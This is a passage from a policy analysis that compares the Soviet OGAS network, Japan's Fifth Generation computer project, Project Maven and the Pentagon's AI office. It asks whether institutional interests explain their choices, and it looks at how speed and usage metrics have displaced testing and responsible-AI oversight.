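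The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could not have built the network anyway. Bodrova and Kalinov found much evidence for this in the party archives. In 1967 the country had 1,470 computers in use, against more than 40,000 in the United States. The president of the Academy of Sciences warned that the Soviet Union produced 22 times fewer computers than the United States and had 65 times less total computing power. Magnetic tape was scarce and often poor, and there was not enough paper for punched cards. The ministry in charge of automation was due to receive an extra 68 million roubles for construction in 1969 and 1970, but by September 1969 Gosplan had released only 12 million. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* points out that Glushkov's design was also rigid and centrally directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West.

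All this makes it very unlikely that 20,000 terminals would have been working by, say, 1975. It is a much weaker explanation of why the state divided the work among ministries. Sharing computers makes more sense when they are scarce, as Kitov originally argued. The Soviet government could have connected two ministries and a few cities first. The United States also started small, beginning its research network, ARPANET, with only four computers in 1969. Incompatible machines would have made even a small Soviet network difficult, but the ministries had no reason to buy compatible ones while each bought for itself.

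The cost of OGAS is a weaker objection than it looks. According to the P2P Foundation's page, Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion roubles and expected a fivefold return. His memoirs put the cost at about 20 billion over fifteen years and the return at 100 billion, so the page's figure is probably the return mistaken for the cost. At 20 billion, the project would have taken less than 1 per cent of the state budget each year. The return is Glushkov's own estimate, and there is no particular reason to believe it.

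Some liberal economists also opposed the network on principle. They thought that the economy needed less central control, and that faster computers would only help planners make bad decisions faster. Enterprise managers survived by hoarding materials and trading favours, so they had a strong incentive to give the network false figures. These are serious objections to OGAS as a policy, and they are unrelated to anyone's budget.

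The decrees of 1966 and 1970 set the stated goal of OGAS, which was to manage the economy better with computers. Separate systems served this goal in part, since a factory can use a payroll program without a national network, but they did little for coordination between ministries. The choice of separate systems followed lines of jurisdiction almost exactly. The third of the four questions fits OGAS badly, because the goal never expired. The nearest evidence is that opposition to sharing persisted through three versions of the plan, in 1959, 1964 and 1970, under two party leaders.

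The party and government had told the ministries to build separate systems, which is the most awkward rival to an explanation based on the ministries' own interests. But the order is weak evidence against that explanation, because ministers sat in the government that issued the decree and had helped to draft the proposals. The ministries' interests probably explain why the Soviet Union had no network at all, since scarcity alone would have kept it small. *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters 2009), an early draft, blames infighting only "in part", which seems about right.

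### Computers that reason

The Fifth Generation project had the opposite problem. It was a state-directed programme with one sponsor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), and nobody managed to persuade the ministry to abandon it.

MITI wanted computers for AI, and its planners thought that AI would consist largely of logical inference. In logic programming, the programmer states what is true and the machine works out the steps by inference. For example, a programmer might enter two facts, that a pump contains a valve and that the valve contains a spring, and a rule that a part contains whatever its own parts contain. If a user asks whether the pump contains a spring, the machine matches the question to the rule, finds the two facts and answers yes. A large problem may need millions of such matches, many of them independent, so a parallel machine could share them among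 hundreds of processors. The target was 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, when existing computers managed perhaps 100,000.

Researchers had more to do with the choice of logic programming than officials did. Kazuhiro Fuchi of MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory championed it, and he became research director of ICOT, the institute that MITI set up for the project in 1982. A drawback emerged later. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one possibility and goes back if it fails. Letting hundreds of processors undo each other's work was too complicated, so in ICOT's parallel language, KL1, a program could not go back once it had chosen a rule. Programmers then had to write much of the search themselves, which removed part of the appeal of logic programming.

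### Why MITI wanted it and the firms did not

By 1980 Japan's computer makers had largely caught up with their American rivals and needed MITI less. Drawing on about a hundred interviews, Callon argues in *Divided Sun* (1995) that the ministry had to find a new role or decline. It was also competing with other parts of government for research money. According to *The Scientist*, in one budget round of the late 1980s the Science and Technology Agency won a 23 per cent increase for its newer programmes, while a MITI programme in basic technology lost 12 per cent. A ten-year project to lead the world in AI offered MITI both a new role and a strong case for research funding.

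The electronics firms initially opposed the project (Fransman 2009, *The Fifth Generation Computer Project, 1982–1991*). They wanted products they could sell and disliked sharing knowledge with competitors. In another MITI consortium, on supercomputers, Fujitsu would not let visiting engineers from NEC and Hitachi ride the bus between the station and its laboratory, in case they overheard trade secrets. The firms eventually lent researchers to ICOT, but MITI paid for the research. Early reports had put the plan at about 100 billion yen over ten years, with industry sharing the cost. MITI spent roughly 54 billion. The yen rose sharply in the meantime, so both sums come to a little over $400 million at the exchange rates of their day, and the shortfall does not show in accounts given in dollars.

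In 1982 the bet on specialised machines was reasonable. American researchers had made it too, and firms such as Symbolics were selling special AI computers at a profit. A few years later, cheap general-purpose workstations had overtaken the specialised machines. MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of Callon's book, says that the Japanese firms wanted to move the research to these workstations, while MITI's officials preferred the original plan. Callon's main explanation is that the Ministry of Finance wanted to see "something in metal" for its money. An inference machine could be shown to visitors, unlike software on an ordinary workstation.

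The review also gives a second, less self-serving reason. Japan's trade surplus was causing trouble with the United States, and futuristic research did not threaten anyone's exports. MITI had to care about this in a way that Fujitsu did not. An official who chose such research to avoid a trade dispute was arguably serving the national goal, even if the choice also suited the ministry.

### What the project produced

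ICOT built a series of parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds at the lower end of its target. Its researchers wrote an operating system in KL1 and a theorem prover that settled some open questions in algebra. Hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. In a two-year follow-on project, ICOT rewrote KL1 to run on ordinary Unix workstations, which was roughly the direction the firms had wanted to take in the 1980s.

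Fuchi complained that critics had first called the goals reckless and then blamed the project for missing them. He and other defenders described it as basic research that had trained a generation of computer scientists and advanced parallel programming. They also said that the press had invented the promise of machines that could converse like people. The argument about basic research has some merit, because firms do not usually pay for such research and somebody should. But the planners had listed speech understanding and machine translation among the project's applications in 1981, and those promises helped to win funding both for the project and for research abroad. In 1983 Britain began the £350 million Alvey Programme of joint research by firms and universities, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its own response, Strategic Computing, which ran until 1993.

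The project does less badly on the four questions than its reputation suggests. ICOT kept to its goal if that goal was to build parallel inference machines. If the goal was instead to strengthen the computer industry, it stopped explaining the choice of hardware around 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. The first goal is more specific, but MITI had largely written it, so we can learn little about MITI from ICOT's adherence to it.

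The second question points to institutional interest, since visible hardware helped MITI with the Ministry of Finance. But the distortion started with the funder, because a finance ministry that can judge hardware but not software will be given hardware, even by officials who would rather deliver something else.

On the third, the specialised machines outlasted the case for them by about five years, but the project ended only a year late and spent about half of what early reports had predicted. An agency that wanted only to maximise its budget would have obtained more money. MITI did look for a successor, however. While ICOT was still at work, the ministry proposed a study of neural networks and other new approaches to machines that could imitate human thought, according to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*. In 1992 it began a new ten-year programme, Real World Computing, so it still had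 an AI project even though the technology had changed completely. The ministry may have wanted a mission more than any particular machine, or it may have learned from its mistake, since neural networks were the better choice.

Honest uncertainty is the main rival explanation for MITI's persistence with special hardware, and quite a strong one up to the mid-1980s. Even afterwards, a workstation could not replace a machine with hundreds of processors, and Fuchi's team believed in their work. Uncertainty explains the later years less well, because the firms that would have had to sell the machines were asking for a change of course. Routine may also explain some of the persistence, since a ten-year plan with fixed stages is easier to complete than to reopen. No political leader seems to have ordered MITI to stay with special hardware.

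### Vetoes and sponsors

Institutional interests probably affected both programmes, although neither depended on officers' careers or untested doctrines of war. These interests worked in opposite directions because the programmes needed different things from other organisations. OGAS needed data and obedience from ministries that it would have weakened, and each ministry could delay it with little harm to itself. Allison's Model III predicts the result fairly well, since the systems the Soviet Union built were divided along the same lines as the offices that had bargained over them. The Fifth Generation needed only money from MITI and some staff from the firms. A firm that disliked the project could lend a few researchers and carry on with its usual business, so nobody had a strong reason to stop it.

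The consequences of the mistake were also easier to see in Japan, where anyone could compare an inference machine with a Sun Microsystems workstation, and the firms did. Soviet planners had no working OGAS to compare with their separate systems, and the ministries that ran those systems also supplied most of the figures on their performance.

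## Project Maven and the measures of success for targeting software

Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon started in 2017, may be a counterexample to much of this. A small team began it outside the normal channels for buying weapons, and many people in the field seem to like the result. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users for Maven's main product. If the software spreads because it is useful, we don't need to explain its spread by anyone's wish for a bigger budget. But officials usually try to show that Maven is useful by counting users, targets and staff no longer needed, and these numbers can all improve without any change in military results.

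### From drone video to strikes

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to automate some of this work, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it. The encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force calling it a "pilot project" that would spread AI through the rest of the department. By December people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the first models.

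The Maven Smart System now covers most of the steps from seeing an object to attacking it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains these steps. If a drone films a missile launcher in a field, a computer-vision model recognises the shape and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a possible target. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

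Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Palantir has since added large language models, which staff can use to get answers to questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

People still approve the targets, but the software affects what they look at first. An analyst with forty yellow boxes to check may not search the rest of the field for a launcher the model missed.

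### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google was an early partner in Project Maven and supplied image-recognition software. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew its contract. Palantir took over soon afterwards as the main industry partner, so the work continued. Google has more recently agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS.

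In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million to extend the software to five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Its budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network for directing fire.

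It is not entirely clear who owns the system. The Marine Corps calls it government-owned and contractor-operated, but Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, has called it Palantir's product. The government owns the data, but the system runs on Palantir's platform, so replacing the company could be difficult. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir's software became the main platform for all command and control, the Pentagon would be locked in "for a decade" (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)).

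### Who gained control

Maven's founding team belonged to the office of the under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided most of the programme between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took the imagery work and the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's AI office took the text-based functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. This split responsibility for a product whose main attraction was combining everything on one screen.

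The NGA clearly valued its share of Maven. In May 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, called it "our marquee targeting program of record", according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software in major expansion*. In December 2025 a Department of War account of an Army exercise still described the software as the NGA's.

Three months later, on 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo that moved the administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System from the NGA to the AI office. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a 30-day deadline for the oversight transfer. The AI office's parent directorate, for research and engineering, took over approving the system's security, and the Army got the contracts. Feinberg also ordered officials to make the system a programme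 of record by the end of September.

Maven already seemed to have this status. In a 2024 press release, Palantir said Maven had gained it under the NGA in 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the two transitions differed, the NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. The earlier programme probably covered the NGA's wider Maven work, including computer vision, while Feinberg's order covers Palantir's platform.

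Feinberg said the change was needed to provide stable funding and clear accountability. Stable funding is a good reason to give the software a budget line, but it does not explain why the NGA should lose control of it. His plan to make Maven central to joint command and control explains the move better, since the AI office already worked on joint command and control. However, the AI office may not keep the programme, because Feinberg asked for a plan that might give it to a new command-and-control office.

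The new status could also undermine the loose structure that made Maven unusual. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, told DefenseScoop that Maven had succeeded "because it has very little structure" and would probably have grown less if it had become a programme of record earlier. But she thought the change would push the armed services to provide training and maintenance, which they had neglected.

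### Counting users

The Maven Smart System had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025, and the number has grown about fivefold in the sixteen months since. The range of users has also widened. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the system now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard wants it too.

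People who dislike software tend to avoid it, so the growth is some evidence that Maven works. But the AI office was paying for the licences, so commands had little reason to ask whether the software was worth the price. The Marine Corps provides better evidence, because it used money it could have spent on something else. In 2025 one of its field forces made an urgent request for an AI system to help run battles, and the service bought its own licence (U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS*).

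The later Marine figures are harder to interpret. On 7 July 2026, an application inside Maven became the official platform for the service's operational reports (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026). Before a conference in August, the service cited 5,500 users in the previous month as evidence of growing demand, but some of them may only have been filing required reports.

In October the Marine Corps went further and ordered organisations at every level to give authorised personnel their own Maven accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The previous licence had covered only certain commands and one secret network, and the new one added the reserves and all the networks that a person may use. This may well help units to share information, but the number of Marine accounts will now mainly measure compliance with the order. A more informative measure of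 success would be the number of people who open Maven when they have an alternative.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which says that in its 2023 and 2024 exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises were part of a series called Scarlet Dragon, in which the corps's soldiers developed the software with several companies. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* is the main study of this work.

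This comes closer to measuring military value than the number of accounts does, because it compares the labour needed for roughly the same performance. But the comparison comes from an exercise rather than a war, and it counts only the 20 people in the cell. They relied on others to label images, maintain the models and fix the software. Whitworth mentioned Palantir's experts, the NGA's own and about a dozen subcontractors. The saving is probably large, but we can't take the ratio of a hundred to one literally.

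The corps also set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or half that if two people had to agree. Whitworth said that the decisions should be "high-quality" and that they include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty to reject a tractor that the model has labelled as a tank, but it is not long to decide whether anyone is in the house next door.

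There is less public information on accuracy. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. That year John Cogbill, a general in the corps, graded the system "C". He warned that AI could lead users to the wrong conclusion and described regular checks for such errors, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. CSIS says that Maven has improved a great deal since, but gives no new error rate.

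Claims of time saved in the Iran war have similar problems. Specialists at Transportation Command built about 33 applications in Maven during the first two weeks, including one that summarised a day's movements in 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the applications are still in use, which is a reasonable record for quick prototypes. But all these figures come from one official, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent confirmation.

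### Targets in Iran

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say the total passed 2,000 within 96 hours. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

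Steckler also cites an NGA official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that a large language model raised it to 5,000. But the campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average only about 340 a day. The two figures count different things, because staff reject some of the targets they process and may look at others twice. Even so, the gap is so wide that after the first day the campaign was probably limited by the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets rather than by the speed of the software. If so, doubling that speed again would double Maven's measured performance but have little effect on the enemy.

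Steckler concludes that Maven greatly increased the speed and scale of the bombing without bringing strategic success, and compares its target counts with the tallies of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. Blaming software for a war's strategy would be unfair. A better test would be how often targets were correctly labelled, how many civilians died in error, and how often a strike stopped the enemy doing something. Investigators need weeks to establish these things, whereas the number of targets struck is available the same evening. Officials cite the numbers that are easiest to collect, as Wilson's theory would predict.

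### Lavender and the Gospel

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza suggests what can happen when an army processes targets faster than it can find good ones. Most of it is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, had said publicly that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

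Abraham's April 2024 article described Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held throughout, some 3,700 of these people were not militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. One said superiors shouted at them for more targets. The army could also get more targets without any new information about people, by lowering the score at which someone counted as a militant.

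The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, and in November 2023 it publicised a "target factory" that had identified more than 12,000 targets.

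All six officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army has examined the software or its records. Officers who regret a strike may also prefer to blame a machine or a superior. Their accounts agree on the main points, though, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long officers spent on it. Even if they are right about the pressure, it may not reflect an institutional interest. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, political leaders had promised to destroy the organisation, and commanders who demanded more targets may have been carrying out that policy. The case is better evidence that demanding a higher count of targets can lead to worse choices of targets, whoever makes the demand. It does not show that American officers use Maven in this way.

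### Is Maven a counterexample?

Maven's original goal explains its early choices well. Analysts had too much video, so the team built software to sort it. The later goal is so broad that it could justify almost any extension, including the one into budgeting. Feinberg wants "decision advantage" through joint command and control. But CSIS cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that in April 2025 the Pentagon had no framework to guide this work and had not specified concrete goals for it.

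Budget and jurisdiction had little to do with how the software spread at first, but they have had a lot to do with who has controlled it since 2022. Drones and satellites still produce more images than people can review, so Maven has not clearly outlasted its purpose, although pilot projects are supposed to end and the campaign against Islamic State shrank years ago.

Usefulness is therefore a strong rival explanation to institutional interest, at least up to 2025. Cogbill said that his corps would welcome any system that performed better, whereas Niskanen would expect an agency to protect its product. The corps' enthusiasm fits Rosen's theory quite well. Its commander in 2020, Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". He later took the approach to Central Command, where his success could encourage ambitious younger officers to follow.

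Direct orders explain more of what has happened since. Feinberg moved the programme and gave it a budget line, and the Marine Corps ordered its commands to hand out accounts. Palantir had a commercial interest in both decisions, and Probasco thinks the company wanted the new status. These decisions make it harder for a unit to stop using Maven, though they don't make it less useful. The Pentagon could answer some of the doubts by disclosing error rates. It has a legitimate reason not to publish them, because an enemy who knew that snow confuses the software would exploit that, but this reason doesn't apply to congressional committees, which can read classified reports.

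## The Pentagon's central AI office and its responsible-AI staff

The office that took over the Maven Smart System in 2026 also employs a small group that works to make military AI safe and trustworthy. By early 2026, most of that group's posts were vacant. The office gains money and standing by deploying software, so it might well neglect the people who could slow it down. The secretary of defense had also told the office in writing to hurry, but some of the neglect began before he gave that instruction.

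### Four forms in eight years

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018, under its chief information officer. Jack Shanahan, who had led Project Maven, became its first director. The centre's budget rose from roughly $90 million in its first full year to more than $240 million in the next. At the start of 2021, Congress had the centre report to the deputy secretary and let it sign some of its own contracts.

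In December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered a merger, and in 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) replaced the JAIC. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes which offices lost standing. The Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers, now reported to the secretary's office through the CDAO. The department's chief data officer also had to work with the CDAO, but a statute required him to keep reporting through the chief information officer, so he had two superiors. Congress probably lost little by the merger. Niskanen warned that mergers remove competition between agencies, but these bodies had mostly done different jobs.

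The new office had high rank but vague powers. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that two of the documents defining its role had still been drafts that June, and that other parts of the department were unclear about its responsibilities.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lost rank in August 2025, when the department put it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) notes that some analysts expected the move to sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said the office could instead move faster because a single technology chief now oversaw the department's innovation work. Nearly all of the office's Defense Digital Service had resigned in the spring of 2025, and the CDAO's head, Douglas Matty, left within a year to work on the Golden Dome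 missile defence programme. Cameron Stanley, who replaced him in January 2026, was the office's fourth permanent head since 2022.

The office's authority then grew even though its rank had fallen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed it to order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and in March it received Maven. Michael gained the most, acquiring the AI office in 2025 and a board with the power to waive rules in 2026. He also belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, the group President Trump formed to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

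The November 2026 renaming brought no announced change in powers, money or staff. According to Vincent, universities and companies usually use "artificial superintelligence" to mean hypothetical systems that would surpass human-level general intelligence. The Pentagon now uses "super intelligence" for chatbots and data platforms. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside a submarine, The Vanguard USA reports. The Marine Corps message that introduced the term to its personnel did not change the rules on responsible use.

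The office redesigned its website at the same time and removed every name except Stanley's and Mapes's. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon had announced a new director for the system only in August, and would not say who held the post now. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, argued that Congress, contractors and military users all need to know who is accountable for a programme like Maven. The office has no obvious reason for this secrecy, and an unfinished reorganisation may fully explain it.

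### An order to hurry

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued three memos on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main one, a six-page strategy from the Department of War (2026), calls for an "AI-first" military and starts seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader who answers for the results.

Three of the projects concern combat. Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, to help manage battles from planning through to strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Of the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other, Project Grant, concerns deterrence, but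 its description is too vague to say much more about it. The last two projects, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for office work as well as the field. Enterprise Agents automates administrative tasks.

Hegseth set short deadlines, mostly counted from the date of the memo.

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 days after refusing the AI office's request for data | The body that refused must justify itself to Michael |
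| 30 days | Services, commands and agencies name at least three projects to follow the first seven, and hand over catalogues of their data |
| 30 days | Service chiefs and combatant commanders each appoint someone to lead the integration of AI |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The AI office and its suppliers have the newest models ready for military use |
| 60 days | Every component submits plans for hiring AI specialists |
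| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | New AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Each of the seven projects gives a first demonstration with its intended users |

Only the objectivity deadline concerns the quality of a model's answers. Hegseth described objectivity as a ban on ideological tuning that would interfere with a model's ability to answer truthfully. A good truthfulness benchmark would also catch some dangerous errors, but it would not show whether a vision model can recognise a tank in snow.

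In the memo, Hegseth lists data restrictions, security approvals, and contracting and hiring rules as "blockers" to eliminate, along with test and evaluation. Michael's new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

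There is a decent case for much of this. When a program has passed one command's security review, a second command may insist on its own, and Hegseth wants commands to accept each other's approvals. Air University reports that in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he complained that the department's data sits in separate programs where engineers cannot find it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes him saying in the same speech that the department ran on committee cycles of months and years, which he called unacceptable. Delay can harm soldiers if they go without a tool that would have warned them of an attack.

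That argument applies poorly to testing, which may reveal that a weapon does not work, whereas a duplicate security form gives a commander almost no new information. Testing sooner would be a better way to save time. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review which found that Pentagon policies fell short of leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Owen Daniels, a researcher at CSET, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September 2026 that they were increasingly worried about agencies putting adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance.

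### Three people for ten posts

GAO published its main review of the safety staff, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020 and six broader tenets in 2021, and in 2022 it divided the work of applying them into 64 "lines of effort". From the start, officials also justified this work on the grounds that people adopt a system sooner if they trust it. CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to test and monitor systems and streamline rules that held them back.

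In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including one for an ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring that followed the move to Michael's directorate.

In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The 35 completed ones may overstate the department's progress, because some lines of effort are much easier than others. One of the first it finished required each component to name a responsible-AI lead, which is much easier than monitoring a system in the field.

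The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different components are supposed to solve shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had difficulty finding out what others did. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it must meet.

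GAO also surveyed ten components, including all five armed services within the department and several intelligence and combat agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine components had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the responsible-AI tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment.

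Six of the ten components had identified risks in operating their system, and four had found none. The four may be more worrying, because nearly every weapon has risks that should be looked for. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the radio network NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that some projects were at an early stage. Ten cases are also weak evidence about the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more.

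Some of the problems were practical. The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. More staff in the central office could fix the first problem but would do little about the second, which depends on what the contracts require.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the shortage of staff. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to judge by. A better test is GAO's recommendation in December 2023 that the CDAO set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to finish classifying the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September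 2025. Agreeing to a recommendation is easy for the department, so it is weak evidence that the department will act.

### Half the testing office

The largest cut to safety staff was outside the AI office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46, and ended the contracts for outside experts who supported it. Congress created the testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports the results to the secretary and to Congress.

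Hegseth said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and performed tasks the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, as the services also run tests. But the services want their weapons to pass, so a second opinion from someone with no stake in the weapon is worth paying for. The cut also came at a bad time for AI, because a model that its supplier updates every few months may need testing again after each update, unlike a tank, which will behave in much the same way a year after it passes its trials.

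A critical report can lead to a service losing its programme, so the services had a reason to welcome a weaker testing office, but there is no good evidence that they arranged the cut. Hegseth made the decision openly and gave his reasons. The cut was legal because the statute requires the office to exist but does not set the size of its staff. Congress still has the independent testing office it asked for in 1983, with about half as many staff.

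### Counting chatbot users

GenAI.mil is the most visible success the AI office can claim. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Michael said that 80,000 of the department's personnel were using AI tools when the platform opened in December 2025, and 1.5 million by June 2026. Fortune (2026) puts the June figure at about 43 per cent of a workforce of 3.5 million. It would be half of the three million people counted in Hegseth's strategy. A later count gave 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents built on the platform.

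As with Maven, growth on this scale suggests that people find the tools useful, but it does not show how often the tools give wrong answers.

Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress, which he said could take five hours to draft with AI instead of 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a short-staffed team working on a congressionally required report to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Such reports are one of the ways Congress supervises the Pentagon. Little is lost if the 195 hours saved were all spent on formatting and copying, but if some went into checking figures, Congress will know less about the department than it did before.

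In his strategy, Hegseth also told the AI office to measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission, and said that future funding should depend mainly on the results. Usage is much easier to measure, so it is likely to count for more in practice. If a team discovered that its chatbot gave unreliable advice about drug doses and told medics to stop using it for a month, it would be doing the right thing, but its usage figures would fall and it could lose funding at the next budget decision.

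Under the same strategy, the department's cost-assessment director also reviews the funding of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who wants his unit to practise fighting without its computers may therefore have to defend the expense, even though such practice seems prudent against an enemy who can jam them.

### Order or interest?

People in this part of the Pentagon have urged caution before. In 2019 Shanahan said the JAIC would hire an ethicist. In 2023 Craig Martell, the first head of the CDAO, told a conference that he was "scared to death" of what people might do with chatbots, because they sound authoritative even when they are wrong. The office then set up a task force to study the technology. John Cogbill, the general who gave Maven a "C" in 2024, similarly worried that the software might mislead users.

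Three years after Martell's warning, the same office was offering chatbots to the whole department. Better models explain part of this. Institutional interest does not easily explain why the office changed course, because it would have wanted a larger budget in 2023 too. But its orders and leaders had changed. Hegseth's order is also enough to explain the pressure on testing since January 2026, and he personally ordered the cut to the testing office.

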